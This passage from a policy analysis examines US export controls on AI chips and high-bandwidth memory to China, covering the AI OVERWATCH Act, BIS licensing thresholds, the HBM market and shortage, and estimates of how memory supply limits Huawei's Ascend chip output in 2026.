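The case for bargaining is that a restriction is worth more if Washington can trade it for something. China controls most of the world's rare earth processing, and American manufacturers have few alternatives. If Blackwell sales will become harmless in a few years, as Trump believes, it makes sense to get concessions for allowing them while China still wants the chips.

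In such a trade, China could restrict rare earths again after the chips had reached Chinese data centres, when BIS could no longer take them back. Licensing the chips in small batches would reduce this risk, as it would for the H200. Beijing may also be unwilling to offer much in return, since it spent most of 2026 keeping H200s out. Offering to trade a security restriction for soybean purchases would make it harder for officials to argue that the restriction was necessary.

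### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, as the administration moved to approve H200 sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) describes the bill as oversight like that for arms sales. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren led the Senate version, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), with two more senators from each party.

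In July 2026, lawmakers put the act into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the act, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing also objected, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

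The House's 8 December version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) includes the AI Overwatch Act and two related bills, on chip security and chipmaking equipment. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. The controls were not yet law on 9 December, but Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century. When Trump vetoed one in December 2020, Congress overrode the veto.

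#### Chips that BIS would have to refuse

The text that Mast offered for the defence bill in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), requires BIS to refuse every licence to sell China a "restricted" data-centre chip. A chip is restricted if it meets any of these tests:

- It has a TPP of 21,000 or more.
- It has a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 21 or more.
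- It first went on the market after 1 January 2026 and exceeds limits close to those of the current control list, such as a TPP of 4,800.

The H200 passes, with a density of 19.4, but the B200 and B300 fail the first test. The other two tests would stop Nvidia from designing a Blackwell for China. Half a B200 has a TPP of only 18,000, but if its die is about as big as the H200's, its density is about 22, which would fail the second test. Both this chip and the B30A would fail the third test, whatever their density, because they would be new products.

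The third test also lowers the ceiling over time. Nvidia could get licences only for data-centre chips that were on sale before 2026, and it will eventually stop making those. After that, the strongest new data-centre chip it could sell China would be about as weak as the H20, even though the 21,000 figure would still be in the law.

Under the June text, BIS could not change these limits until 24 months after the Commerce Secretary sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. It would first have to consult the committees and win a majority on an interagency committee that also includes the Defense, State and Energy departments. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026) and Faisal both put the ban's minimum length at 18 months, so negotiators may have shortened the wait.

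An 18-month period starting in late December 2026 ends in June 2028, before the earliest date Trump gave in Shenzhen. A 24-month period starting when a strategy is delivered in March 2027 would end in March 2029, after he leaves office.

#### Licences for weaker chips

For weaker AI chips such as the H200, the June text would cancel existing licences and make BIS refuse new ones until two weeks after it submits the strategy. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could end this freeze quickly or prolong it. The strategy must assess whether China would reduce its own chipmaking efforts if it could buy American chips, which is the main factual dispute between supporters and opponents of sales.

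After the freeze, BIS would have to send each proposed licence to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it. It would name the buyer and the quantity, and certify among other things that:

- the buyer doesn't support China's military, intelligence or surveillance work
- the sale won't reduce the supply of chips or components such as HBM to American buyers
- the sale won't harm the American lead in total installed computing power.

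Taken literally, the last certification rules out every sale, because any chip sent to China narrows the lead a little. BIS would presumably read it as ruling out only sales with a significant effect, and would decide what counts as significant. Congress could have written a minimum ratio into the bill, such as ten to one, but the June text doesn't include one.

Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. This is a weak power, because the president can veto the resolution and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. It is modelled on the review of arms sales, where Congress has had a similar power since 1976 but has never blocked a sale with a joint resolution. Trump vetoed three attempts in 2019. The corresponding paragraph of the April Senate bill has only the 30-day wait.

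Review could still deter some sales, because officials would have to give written reasons before the chips shipped. With the H200, the public learned the details of the licences months after BIS approved them.

### Priority for American buyers

Banks and Warren had earlier backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version in December, after Nvidia lobbied against it. The supply certification in the AI OVERWATCH Act has the same aim. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the act, argues that American firms "should not have to wait in line behind customers in countries of concern".

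Under a first-refusal rule, which gives American buyers priority, the limit on China's purchases changes with supply and demand. During a shortage, American buyers take every Blackwell and the rule works like a ban, but in a glut China can buy as many as it likes, even if American security officials are as worried as before. American cloud companies could also keep chips from Chinese competitors by ordering more than they need. The rule is therefore a good answer to the complaint that exports leave American companies short of chips, but it doesn't itself limit how many China can buy.

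The January 2026 rule already requires the exporter to certify that its sales won't delay American orders. The AI OVERWATCH Act would also require BIS to certify the same thing to Congress and attach its analysis. A government official would then be vouching for the claim, but would still depend on Nvidia for much of the information.

### Whether the president should decide

The usual argument for leaving the decision with the president is speed. Chip designs change every year, and a law that sets numerical limits can be out of date before it takes effect. BIS was able to drop its link-speed test by rule in 2023, without new legislation, after Nvidia designed chips around it. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that lawmakers should keep chip controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American chip industry.

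The AI OVERWATCH Act would take away only the freedom to be more lenient. BIS could still refuse licences for chips below the limits and add new products to the control list. That loss of flexibility matters mainly to people who think the United States might need to start selling Blackwells at short notice, either to close a deal with Beijing or to win customers from Huawei. Under Huawei's own plans, its chips won't come close to Blackwell before late 2028, so an 18-month ban would do little harm in that competition. It would do more harm in trade talks, though a president can also use a law he can't change as an excuse for refusing a demand.

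The case against discretion rests largely on how presidents have used it. The US government reversed its H20 policy within months in 2025, and Trump has since changed his public position on Blackwell several times. Some decisions also seem to depend on personal access. Huang has a close relationship with Trump, and Mills reports that Warren pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations. BIS replies that it has a "long track record of transparency with Congress" on H200 licences, according to the Associated Press.

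Chris McGuire argues that the United States should sell China no AI chips at all and that no policy can be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security", as quoted by Lawfare. Congress would go less far, leaving H200 sales to the president, subject to review, and removing his discretion only over Blackwell and newer chips.

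## What high-bandwidth memory is and what the export rule covers

Under a ban on Blackwell sales, Chinese companies could still buy AI chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers, but those chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. Since December 2024, BIS has required a licence to send HBM to China, and by default it refuses licences to supply Chinese companies.

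### How manufacturers build a stack

An HBM stack is a pile of memory dies on top of a base die, which connects them to the processor. The memory dies are DRAM, the kind of memory a laptop uses. Each Micron stack in Nvidia's B300 has twelve DRAM dies, according to TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*. Each die holds 24 gigabits, or 3 gigabytes, so the stack holds 36 gigabytes.

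Manufacturers build a stack roughly as follows:

1. They make DRAM dies on a silicon wafer, etch thousands of narrow holes into each die and fill the holes with copper. These vertical wires are called through-silicon vias.
2. They grind the back of the wafer until it is a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, then etch away a little more silicon to expose the copper.
3. They test the dies, cut up the wafer and pile the good dies onto a base die. Heat and pressure join the contacts of each die to those below, and a filler between the layers holds them together.
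4. They test the finished stack and send it to a packaging plant, which mounts it beside the processor.

A twelve-layer stack usually has to be about as tall as an eight-layer one, because both sit beside the same kind of processor. The dies in a twelve-layer stack are therefore thinner and bend more easily.

The base die contains logic circuits instead of memory, and the newest base dies need an advanced logic factory. Samsung makes its own on a 4-nanometre process, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). SK Hynix used its own process through HBM3E but relies on TSMC's for HBM4.

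### Why one bad die can spoil a stack

Manufacturers can't take a finished stack apart to replace a bad layer, so one bad layer can waste all the good dies in the stack. If each layer has a probability p of working after bonding, and faults are independent, the share of n-layer stacks that work is pⁿ.

| Chance that each layer works | 8-layer stacks that work | 12-layer stacks that work |
|---|---|---|
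| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 dies of 3 gigabytes each and a 95 per cent success rate per layer. If it builds 125 eight-layer stacks, about 83 will work, giving 1,990 gigabytes of usable memory. If it builds 83 twelve-layer stacks, about 45 will work, giving 1,620 gigabytes, nearly a fifth less. At a 99 per cent success rate per layer, the loss is only 4 per cent, so taller stacks reduce an experienced manufacturer's output much less than a beginner's.

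The last row of the table also shows why manufacturers test dies before stacking them. If a tenth of the dies were faulty and nobody checked, more than half of the eight-layer stacks would fail even with perfect bonding. Real losses are somewhat lower than the formula suggests because spare memory cells and connections let manufacturers repair some faults.

### From HBM2E to HBM4

A stack's bandwidth is its number of data connections times the speed of each, divided by 8 to convert bits to bytes. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 connections that each run at up to 9.6 gigabits per second, so its maximum bandwidth is 1,024 × 9.6 / 8, or about 1,229 gigabytes per second.

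| Generation | Data connections | Speed of each (gigabits per second) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Typical capacity per stack | Nvidia chip that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 16 GB | A100 (80 GB version) |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 16 to 24 GB | H100 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.6 | 1,229 | 24 or 36 GB | H200, B200, B300 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 | 36 GB | Rubin |

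These are top speeds, and chip designers often run the memory more slowly. The B300, for example, gets 1,000 gigabytes per second from each of its eight stacks.

HBM4 is the exception, because its makers have well exceeded the standard's speed. All About Circuits gives the standard's limits per stack as 2 terabytes per second and, with sixteen layers, 64 gigabytes. Micron advertises more than 2.8 terabytes per second for a twelve-layer stack, and Samsung's 11.7 gigabits per second per connection works out to about 3 terabytes per second for a stack. Rubin's total of 22 terabytes per second requires 2.75 from each stack, a third more than the standard.

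### Why AI chips need it

The maximum number of tokens per second that a chip can generate for a single user is its memory bandwidth divided by the model's size. For a 70-gigabyte model on the same processor with eight stacks running at the top speeds in the table, the maximum is 53 tokens per second with HBM2E, 94 with HBM3, 140 with HBM3E and 234 with HBM4.

Eight modules of ordinary DDR5 server memory, at about 51 gigabytes per second each, would allow just under 6. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that DDR memory is cheap and dense but too slow, while SRAM, the memory on the processor die, is extremely fast but takes up too much space. It would take 1,400 H100s to hold this model in the shared memory on their dies.

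Memory capacity matters too, because it limits how many users can share each read of the model. In a model designed like Meta's Llama 3 70B, the stored data for a 32,000-token conversation take up nearly 11 gigabytes. After loading the 70-gigabyte model, a B300 has 218 gigabytes left, enough for 20 such conversations. To write one token for each user, it has to read about 285 gigabytes, which it can do 28 times a second, for a total of 560 tokens per second. Its arithmetic circuits could handle tens of thousands of tokens per second, so most of the circuits would be idle.

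Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, which raises the maximum speed at which they can generate text for a single user. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. At one byte per parameter, generating a token requires reading only 37 gigabytes from memory, but storing the whole model still takes at least three B300s.

### The market in 2026

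SK Hynix has led the HBM market for years, but Samsung is catching up quickly. The next table combines revenue shares from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) with Counterpoint's shipment forecasts, quoted in 권 (2026), *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*.

| Maker | Revenue, Q2 2025 | Revenue, Q2 2026 | Shipments, 2026 (forecast) | Shipments, 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
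| SK Hynix | 64% | 50% | 47% | 39% |
| Samsung | 15% | 33% | 32% | 40% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 20% | 21% |

Samsung may already be ahead of SK Hynix in HBM sales. The brokerage Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter of 2026 and SK Hynix sold $7.6 billion (권 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Samsung began shipping HBM4 in February, while technical problems delayed SK Hynix's version. The same export rule applies to both companies, so which one is ahead makes little difference to US export policy.

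#### The shortage

SK Hynix told investors on 28 October that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029. The sold-out claim is slightly overstated. Signed long-term contracts cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the rest of the claim depends on deals still under negotiation, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

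SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). The company is negotiating prices, which gives it good reason to predict scarcity, but Counterpoint also expects tight supply because most new memory factories won't start production until 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

Some customers have responded by ordering eight-layer stacks instead of twelve-layer ones. A supply of 96 dies makes 12 eight-layer stacks or 8 twelve-layer stacks, and each stack has the same number of data connections. The customer therefore gets less memory per stack but can build more AI chips. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK Hynix described the change this way. Nvidia is rumoured to be one of these customers and to have also lowered its bandwidth requirement for HBM4.

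#### Prices

TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise from $1.74 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.84 in 2027, according to 권. A 36-gigabyte stack holds 288 gigabits, so its price would rise from about $500 to $1,100, and the memory for a chip with eight stacks would rise from about $4,000 to $8,800. Rising memory prices are already hurting Nvidia, which expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 per cent, according to 이 (2026), in *[글로벌 이슈K] "엔비디아도 못 피한 원가 압박"···삼성·SK하이닉스, 가격 협상력 커졌다*.

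High-bandwidth memory (HBM) used to cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as ordinary memory (SemiAnalysis, *The Memory Wall*). By mid-2026, the two sold at nearly the same price per gigabyte, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). They compete for the same factory capacity, and HBM takes more silicon and more work per gigabyte, so memory makers now want much higher prices for HBM.

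The shortage weakens the commercial case for selling HBM to China. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can sell everything they make elsewhere, so the ban costs them little for now, and any stacks they sold to China would come out of other customers' orders. The ban makes HBM much more expensive for Chinese buyers. A Shenzhen broker put the price of a smuggled HBM3E stack at about $4,000 (Stan, 2026, *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*), roughly eight times the average contract price for a 36-gigabyte stack.

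### The December 2024 rule

The HBM control is part of BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS argued that Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, so restricting it would slow China's efforts to make its own. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and companies had to comply with the HBM provisions by 31 December.

#### How BIS measures memory

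BIS controls HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This density is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area, or by the package's area if the stack is inside one. BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. The next table compares HBM stacks with the limit using approximate package sizes, which vary slightly between makers.

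| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 graphics memory | 128 | 168 | 0.8 |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2E | 461 | 110 | 4.2 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 |
| HBM3E | 1,229 | 121 | 10.2 |

Even HBM2, which dates from 2016, exceeds the limit. An HBM4 stack would have to cover more than 1,000 square millimetres to fall below it, an area larger than an H100's processor die. Graphics memory is well below the limit, so Chinese chip designers who can accept much lower bandwidth can still buy it without needing a licence under this provision.

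BIS set the limit on bandwidth density because a designer could get around a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. It added performance density to the AI chip rules for the same reason. The definition also covers memory that doesn't follow the industry's HBM standards, so a manufacturer can't avoid the controls by inventing its own format.

A Chinese company also needs a licence for the technology and software used to develop or produce HBM, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. BIS put machines that etch through-silicon vias on the control list if they can cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide and meet standards for speed and evenness. It also added some machines that expose the copper after grinding.

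#### Stacks made in South Korea

Most HBM never passes through the United States, so the control depends on the foreign direct product rule. In a neighbouring provision on chipmaking machines, BIS presumes that every integrated circuit was made with at least one American tool. A stack that SK Hynix makes in Icheon and ships directly to Shanghai therefore needs a US licence. The rule exempts chipmaking machines shipped from certain allied countries, but not HBM.

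Exporters need a licence to send HBM to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. They also need one to send HBM anywhere else if they know it is going to a company headquartered in one of those places. BIS presumes approval if neither the buyer nor its parent is headquartered in one of them, as with a South Korean company's own plant in China. It presumes denial for all other applications.

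BIS also issued a temporary general licence, valid until 31 December 2026, to give companies time to adjust. Companies that meet its conditions can send HBM to China for assembly into products such as consumer electronics, or into AI chips for approved users elsewhere.

#### The licence exception

BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets some stacks into China without a licence, but only if their density is below 3.3. By the estimates above, ordinary HBM2 qualifies and HBM2E doesn't. The other conditions are meant to keep track of each stack:

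- The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed allied country, which includes South Korea.
- The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging plant, with no distributors.
- The finished chip must normally be too weak to fall under the AI chip controls.
- An American or allied packaging company must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other company must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the stacks.

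If the count of returned stacks is off by more than 1 per cent, the exporter must either stop shipments until it finds out why or report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days. On an order of 10,000 stacks, up to 100 could go missing without the exporter having to do either. These losses would matter little for AI, since the exception covers only memory that was already old in 2024.

#### Memory already packaged with a processor

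The HBM control doesn't apply to memory packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. BIS then looks only at the processor's TPP and performance density. A stack's own base die doesn't count as a processor; if it did, every HBM stack would be exempt.

BIS reasoned that the controls on AI chips were enough to restrict the memory inside them. That is true of a powerful chip such as the B300, but a weak processor needs no licence however much HBM comes with it. Until April 2025, for example, Nvidia could ship the H20 to China with 96 gigabytes of HBM3 on each chip, while its Chinese competitors couldn't buy the same memory by itself. Smugglers have since reportedly exploited the provision to get memory into China.

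The January 2026 rule on the H200 widened the difference between how the US treats high-bandwidth memory inside a finished chip and memory exported separately. Each H200 carries six stacks of HBM3E, so if all of the nearly 880,000 chips BIS had approved by May were H200s, they would contain about 5.3 million stacks. A Chinese chip designer that applied to import a single stack on its own would face a presumption of denial.

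#### Why Chinese companies stockpiled first

BIS restricted AI chips in October 2022 but did not restrict HBM for another 26 months. During that time, most Chinese companies could legally buy it from South Korea. They had good reason to expect restrictions, since BIS had already tightened the chip rules once, and by the summer of 2024 the press was reporting that Washington planned to restrict memory too. They also had no domestic supplier. Even in November 2026, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026).

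HBM is also easy to stockpile. It keeps for years, and a million stacks without their trays would fit in a bathtub. An export rule can't recover memory already in a Chinese warehouse. By October 2025, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found South Korean HBM from before the restrictions, according to IFP.

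## How memory supply limits Chinese AI chip production

Most of the AI chips Huawei made in 2025 used South Korean memory from before the ban, and Huawei has probably used up the last of it in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026 will use Chinese HBM. The others will use foreign HBM or a slower kind of memory.

### The scarcest input

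An AI chip needs processor dies, HBM stacks and a place on a packaging line, and extra supplies of one can't make up for a shortage of another. A company's output is therefore the smallest of three numbers:

- its usable processor dies, divided by the dies in each chip
- its HBM stacks, divided by the stacks in each chip
- the number of chips its packaging plants can assemble.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had 2 million dies and 4 million stacks, it would have enough memory for only 500,000 chips, and half the dies would be left over. Another 800,000 stacks would be enough for 100,000 more chips, while extra dies would go unused. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of chips survive assembly, so 500,000 sets of parts would yield 400,000 working chips.

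#### Processor dies

TSMC made 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, enough for 800,000 of the older, single-die 910B and 1.05 million 910Cs, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in a later SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, mostly 910Cs. Those chips needed about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million allowing for assembly losses. TSMC's dies could have covered all of them, so Huawei's shipments up to 2025 don't prove that a Chinese factory can make Ascend dies in large numbers.

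Huawei now depends on a factory owned by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. A wafer holds about 80 dies the size of the 910C's, and IFP cites estimates that 5 to 20 per cent of SMIC's Ascend dies work. The next table shows what SMIC could make in a year if it used a third of its 2026 capacity, or 20,000 wafers a month, for the 910C.

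| Share of dies that work | Usable dies per wafer | Usable dies per year | 910Cs, before assembly losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 1.0 million | 480,000 |
| 12.5% | 10 | 2.4 million | 1.2 million |
| 20% | 16 | 3.8 million | 1.9 million |

#### Packaging

Packaging capacity is the least known of the three inputs. Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. It assumes memory limits production, and notes that its estimates of chip output from Chinese HBM would be upper bounds if packaging or dies ran short first.

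#### The Korean stockpile

Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the ban, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung, which had failed to win orders from Western AI chip designers, sold 11.4 million of them directly to China, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its compliance deadline. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

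Epoch AI estimates how many of these stacks were left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used them in about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, and assembly losses raise the number used to 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make 280,000 working 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because HBM smuggled in during 2025 would have let Huawei save some of its stockpile, for a total of 430,000 in 2026.

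### What Chinese memory makers can supply

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, is the main domestic source of HBM. A smaller company, XMC, makes perhaps a tenth as much.

In October 2025, IFP calculated how many AI chips CXMT's memory could support in 2026. The forecast supply of 2.2 million stacks, at eight per chip, would be enough for 275,000 Ascend 910Cs. A 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, a fifth of the 60,000 that IFP uses for a B300, so these chips would equal 55,000 B300s, or 0.8 per cent of what IFP expected American companies to produce that year. Allowing for assembly losses would reduce the total to the equivalent of 44,000 B300s.

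The forecast of 2.2 million stacks came from SemiAnalysis. A month earlier, Patel and colleagues had forecast almost the same number, about 2 million stacks, and 250,000 to 300,000 chips. The two calculations agree because they share an input, and both would be wrong if CXMT fell behind schedule.

#### What CXMT made in 2026

IFP expected CXMT to produce HBM3 in 2026, but CXMT fell behind. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, citing the Korean press, reports that its HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production within the year. In June, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) wrote in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT was struggling to make eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip to HBM3E.

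CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities by the end of August, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026). In late October, two unnamed people told Reuters that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers, and one of the two people expected limited production within two months (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). Morgan Stanley dates the start of mass production to November, according to 장 (2026, *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*).

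CXMT's share prospectus doesn't mention HBM, so the company's HBM output has to be estimated from the number of wafers it sets aside for HBM. Wang and colleagues put this at about 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 and expected nearly 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. If the number rose steadily, and a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished AI chip, as Epoch AI assumes, about 100,000 wafers were ready in time for chips made in 2026. Each wafer holds about 520 HBM-size dies, enough for 65 eight-layer stacks before yield losses. At a yield of 25 per cent, CXMT would have made about 1.6 million working stacks.

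Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Huawei chips with Chinese HBM implies a similar total of about 1.5 million stacks from all Chinese makers. Both figures are probably too high because they assume that CXMT was making usable stacks for much of the year. That is hard to reconcile with the accounts of Reuters' sources, who in October were still waiting for limited production to begin.

#### Yield

Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E was usable in October, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, according to Popa. CXMT's version also performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in testing. Wang and colleagues had estimated a similar yield for CXMT's eight-layer HBM3. They assumed that 35 per cent of the memory dies work and that 70 per cent of the stacks built from good dies survive, which gives an overall yield of about 25 per cent.

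A 70 per cent survival rate for eight-layer stacks implies that each layer succeeds about 95.6 per cent of the time. At that rate, only 58 per cent of twelve-layer stacks would survive, and the overall yield would fall to about 20 per cent, or less if the thinner dies in a taller stack fail more often.

The latest estimates of CXMT's HBM3E yield are about 25 per cent after final testing, from the investment bank Nomura on 3 December, and about 40 per cent, from Morgan Stanley two days later. The banks may have measured different stages of production. According to a Chinese report cited by 장, Samsung and SK Hynix managed only 10 to 20 per cent when they began making HBM3E in 2024. People in the Chinese industry expect CXMT to reach 50 to 70 per cent by the second quarter of 2027. If the current yield is 25 per cent, that would at least double its output from the same wafers. However, the opening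 of CXMT's HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has slipped from the middle of 2026 to the end of the year.

#### Why CXMT doesn't make more

CXMT has plenty of capacity to make memory wafers. Wang and colleagues expected it to be able to make about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with less than a tenth of that capacity used for HBM. If half of its total capacity went to HBM at a 25 per cent yield, CXMT could make about 34 million stacks a year.

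To make more HBM, CXMT would first need equipment to convert its production lines, and the US restricts some of that equipment. CXMT also has little commercial reason to hurry. A wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and CXMT earned an operating margin of about 70 per cent in early 2026 by selling almost entirely ordinary memory. The state owns a large part of CXMT and wants Chinese AI chips, so Wang and colleagues expect political pressure to shift more of the company's production to HBM, reaching about 100,000 wafers a month in 2028.

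### How yield and stacks per chip change the result

The Ascend 950DT, Huawei's newest chip with HBM, has four stacks, half as many as the 910C. The next table applies different yields to the same 100,000 CXMT wafers, enough for 6.5 million eight-layer stacks before losses. It leaves out assembly losses and assumes that every stack goes to one kind of chip.

| HBM yield | Working stacks | 910Cs (eight stacks) | 950DTs (four stacks) |
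|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 million | 163,000 | 325,000 |
| 25% | 1.6 million | 203,000 | 406,000 |
| 40% | 2.6 million | 325,000 | 650,000 |
| 70% | 4.6 million | 569,000 | 1.1 million |

CXMT would nearly triple its output without using more wafers if it matched SK Hynix's yield. The difference between the two banks' estimates corresponds to a million stacks.

Using fewer stacks per chip helps less than the table suggests. The 950DT has a TPP of about 8,000, two-thirds of the 910C's, so switching to it doubles the number of chips but increases total computing power by only a third. In 8-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 4,500 per stack, compared with 2,000 for the 950DT and 1,500 for the 910C.

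Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. By 2028, it expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9-fold, which would leave Nvidia about 100-fold ahead. More memory will therefore help Huawei less unless its processors also improve.

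### What Huawei made in 2026

Huawei's output is far higher than Chinese HBM alone would allow. The next table shows Epoch AI's median estimates of chip counts. The last column converts them to H100 equivalents using Epoch AI's speed figures, which put a 950 at about 0.5 H100s and a 910C at about 0.8.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
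| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chinese HBM supports only about 14 per cent of this computing power, or roughly 32,000 B300-equivalents. If CXMT made half as much HBM as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's total would fall by 7 per cent.

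Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. They considered graphics memory and LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, unsuitable for leading models. But Huawei designed a chip that uses slower memory, and that chip accounts for half the units in Epoch AI's estimate. This is the least certain part of the estimate because the figure of 750,000 units comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, not a count of shipments.

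Foreign HBM accounts for more than two-fifths of the estimated computing power. Most of that came from the stockpile, which Huawei can use only once. To match its 2026 output in 2027, Huawei would need more smuggled or Chinese HBM, or customers for even more chips with slow memory.

### Signs of a shortage

Huawei has asked some customers to find HBM themselves, according to a report in The Information summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). It has also told some that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which neither company may sell to China. This suggests that Huawei does not have a reliable Chinese supplier of HBM.

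The Shenzhen broker who priced a smuggled HBM3E stack at about $4,000 told The Information that such a stack had cost several hundred dollars a year earlier. The worldwide shortage explains only a small part of that increase, since contract prices are still about an eighth of the broker's price. At that price, the four stacks in Huawei's 950DT would cost $16,000, and Epoch AI guesses that the whole chip sells for about $20,000. Huawei would therefore have good reason to let its customers buy the smuggled memory themselves.

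But the price comes from one unnamed dealer. The Information doesn't report volumes, and the full extent of the smuggling is unclear. The price of a few smuggled stacks also includes a premium for the smuggler's risk, so it may be a poor guide to what Huawei pays for a large order. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020.

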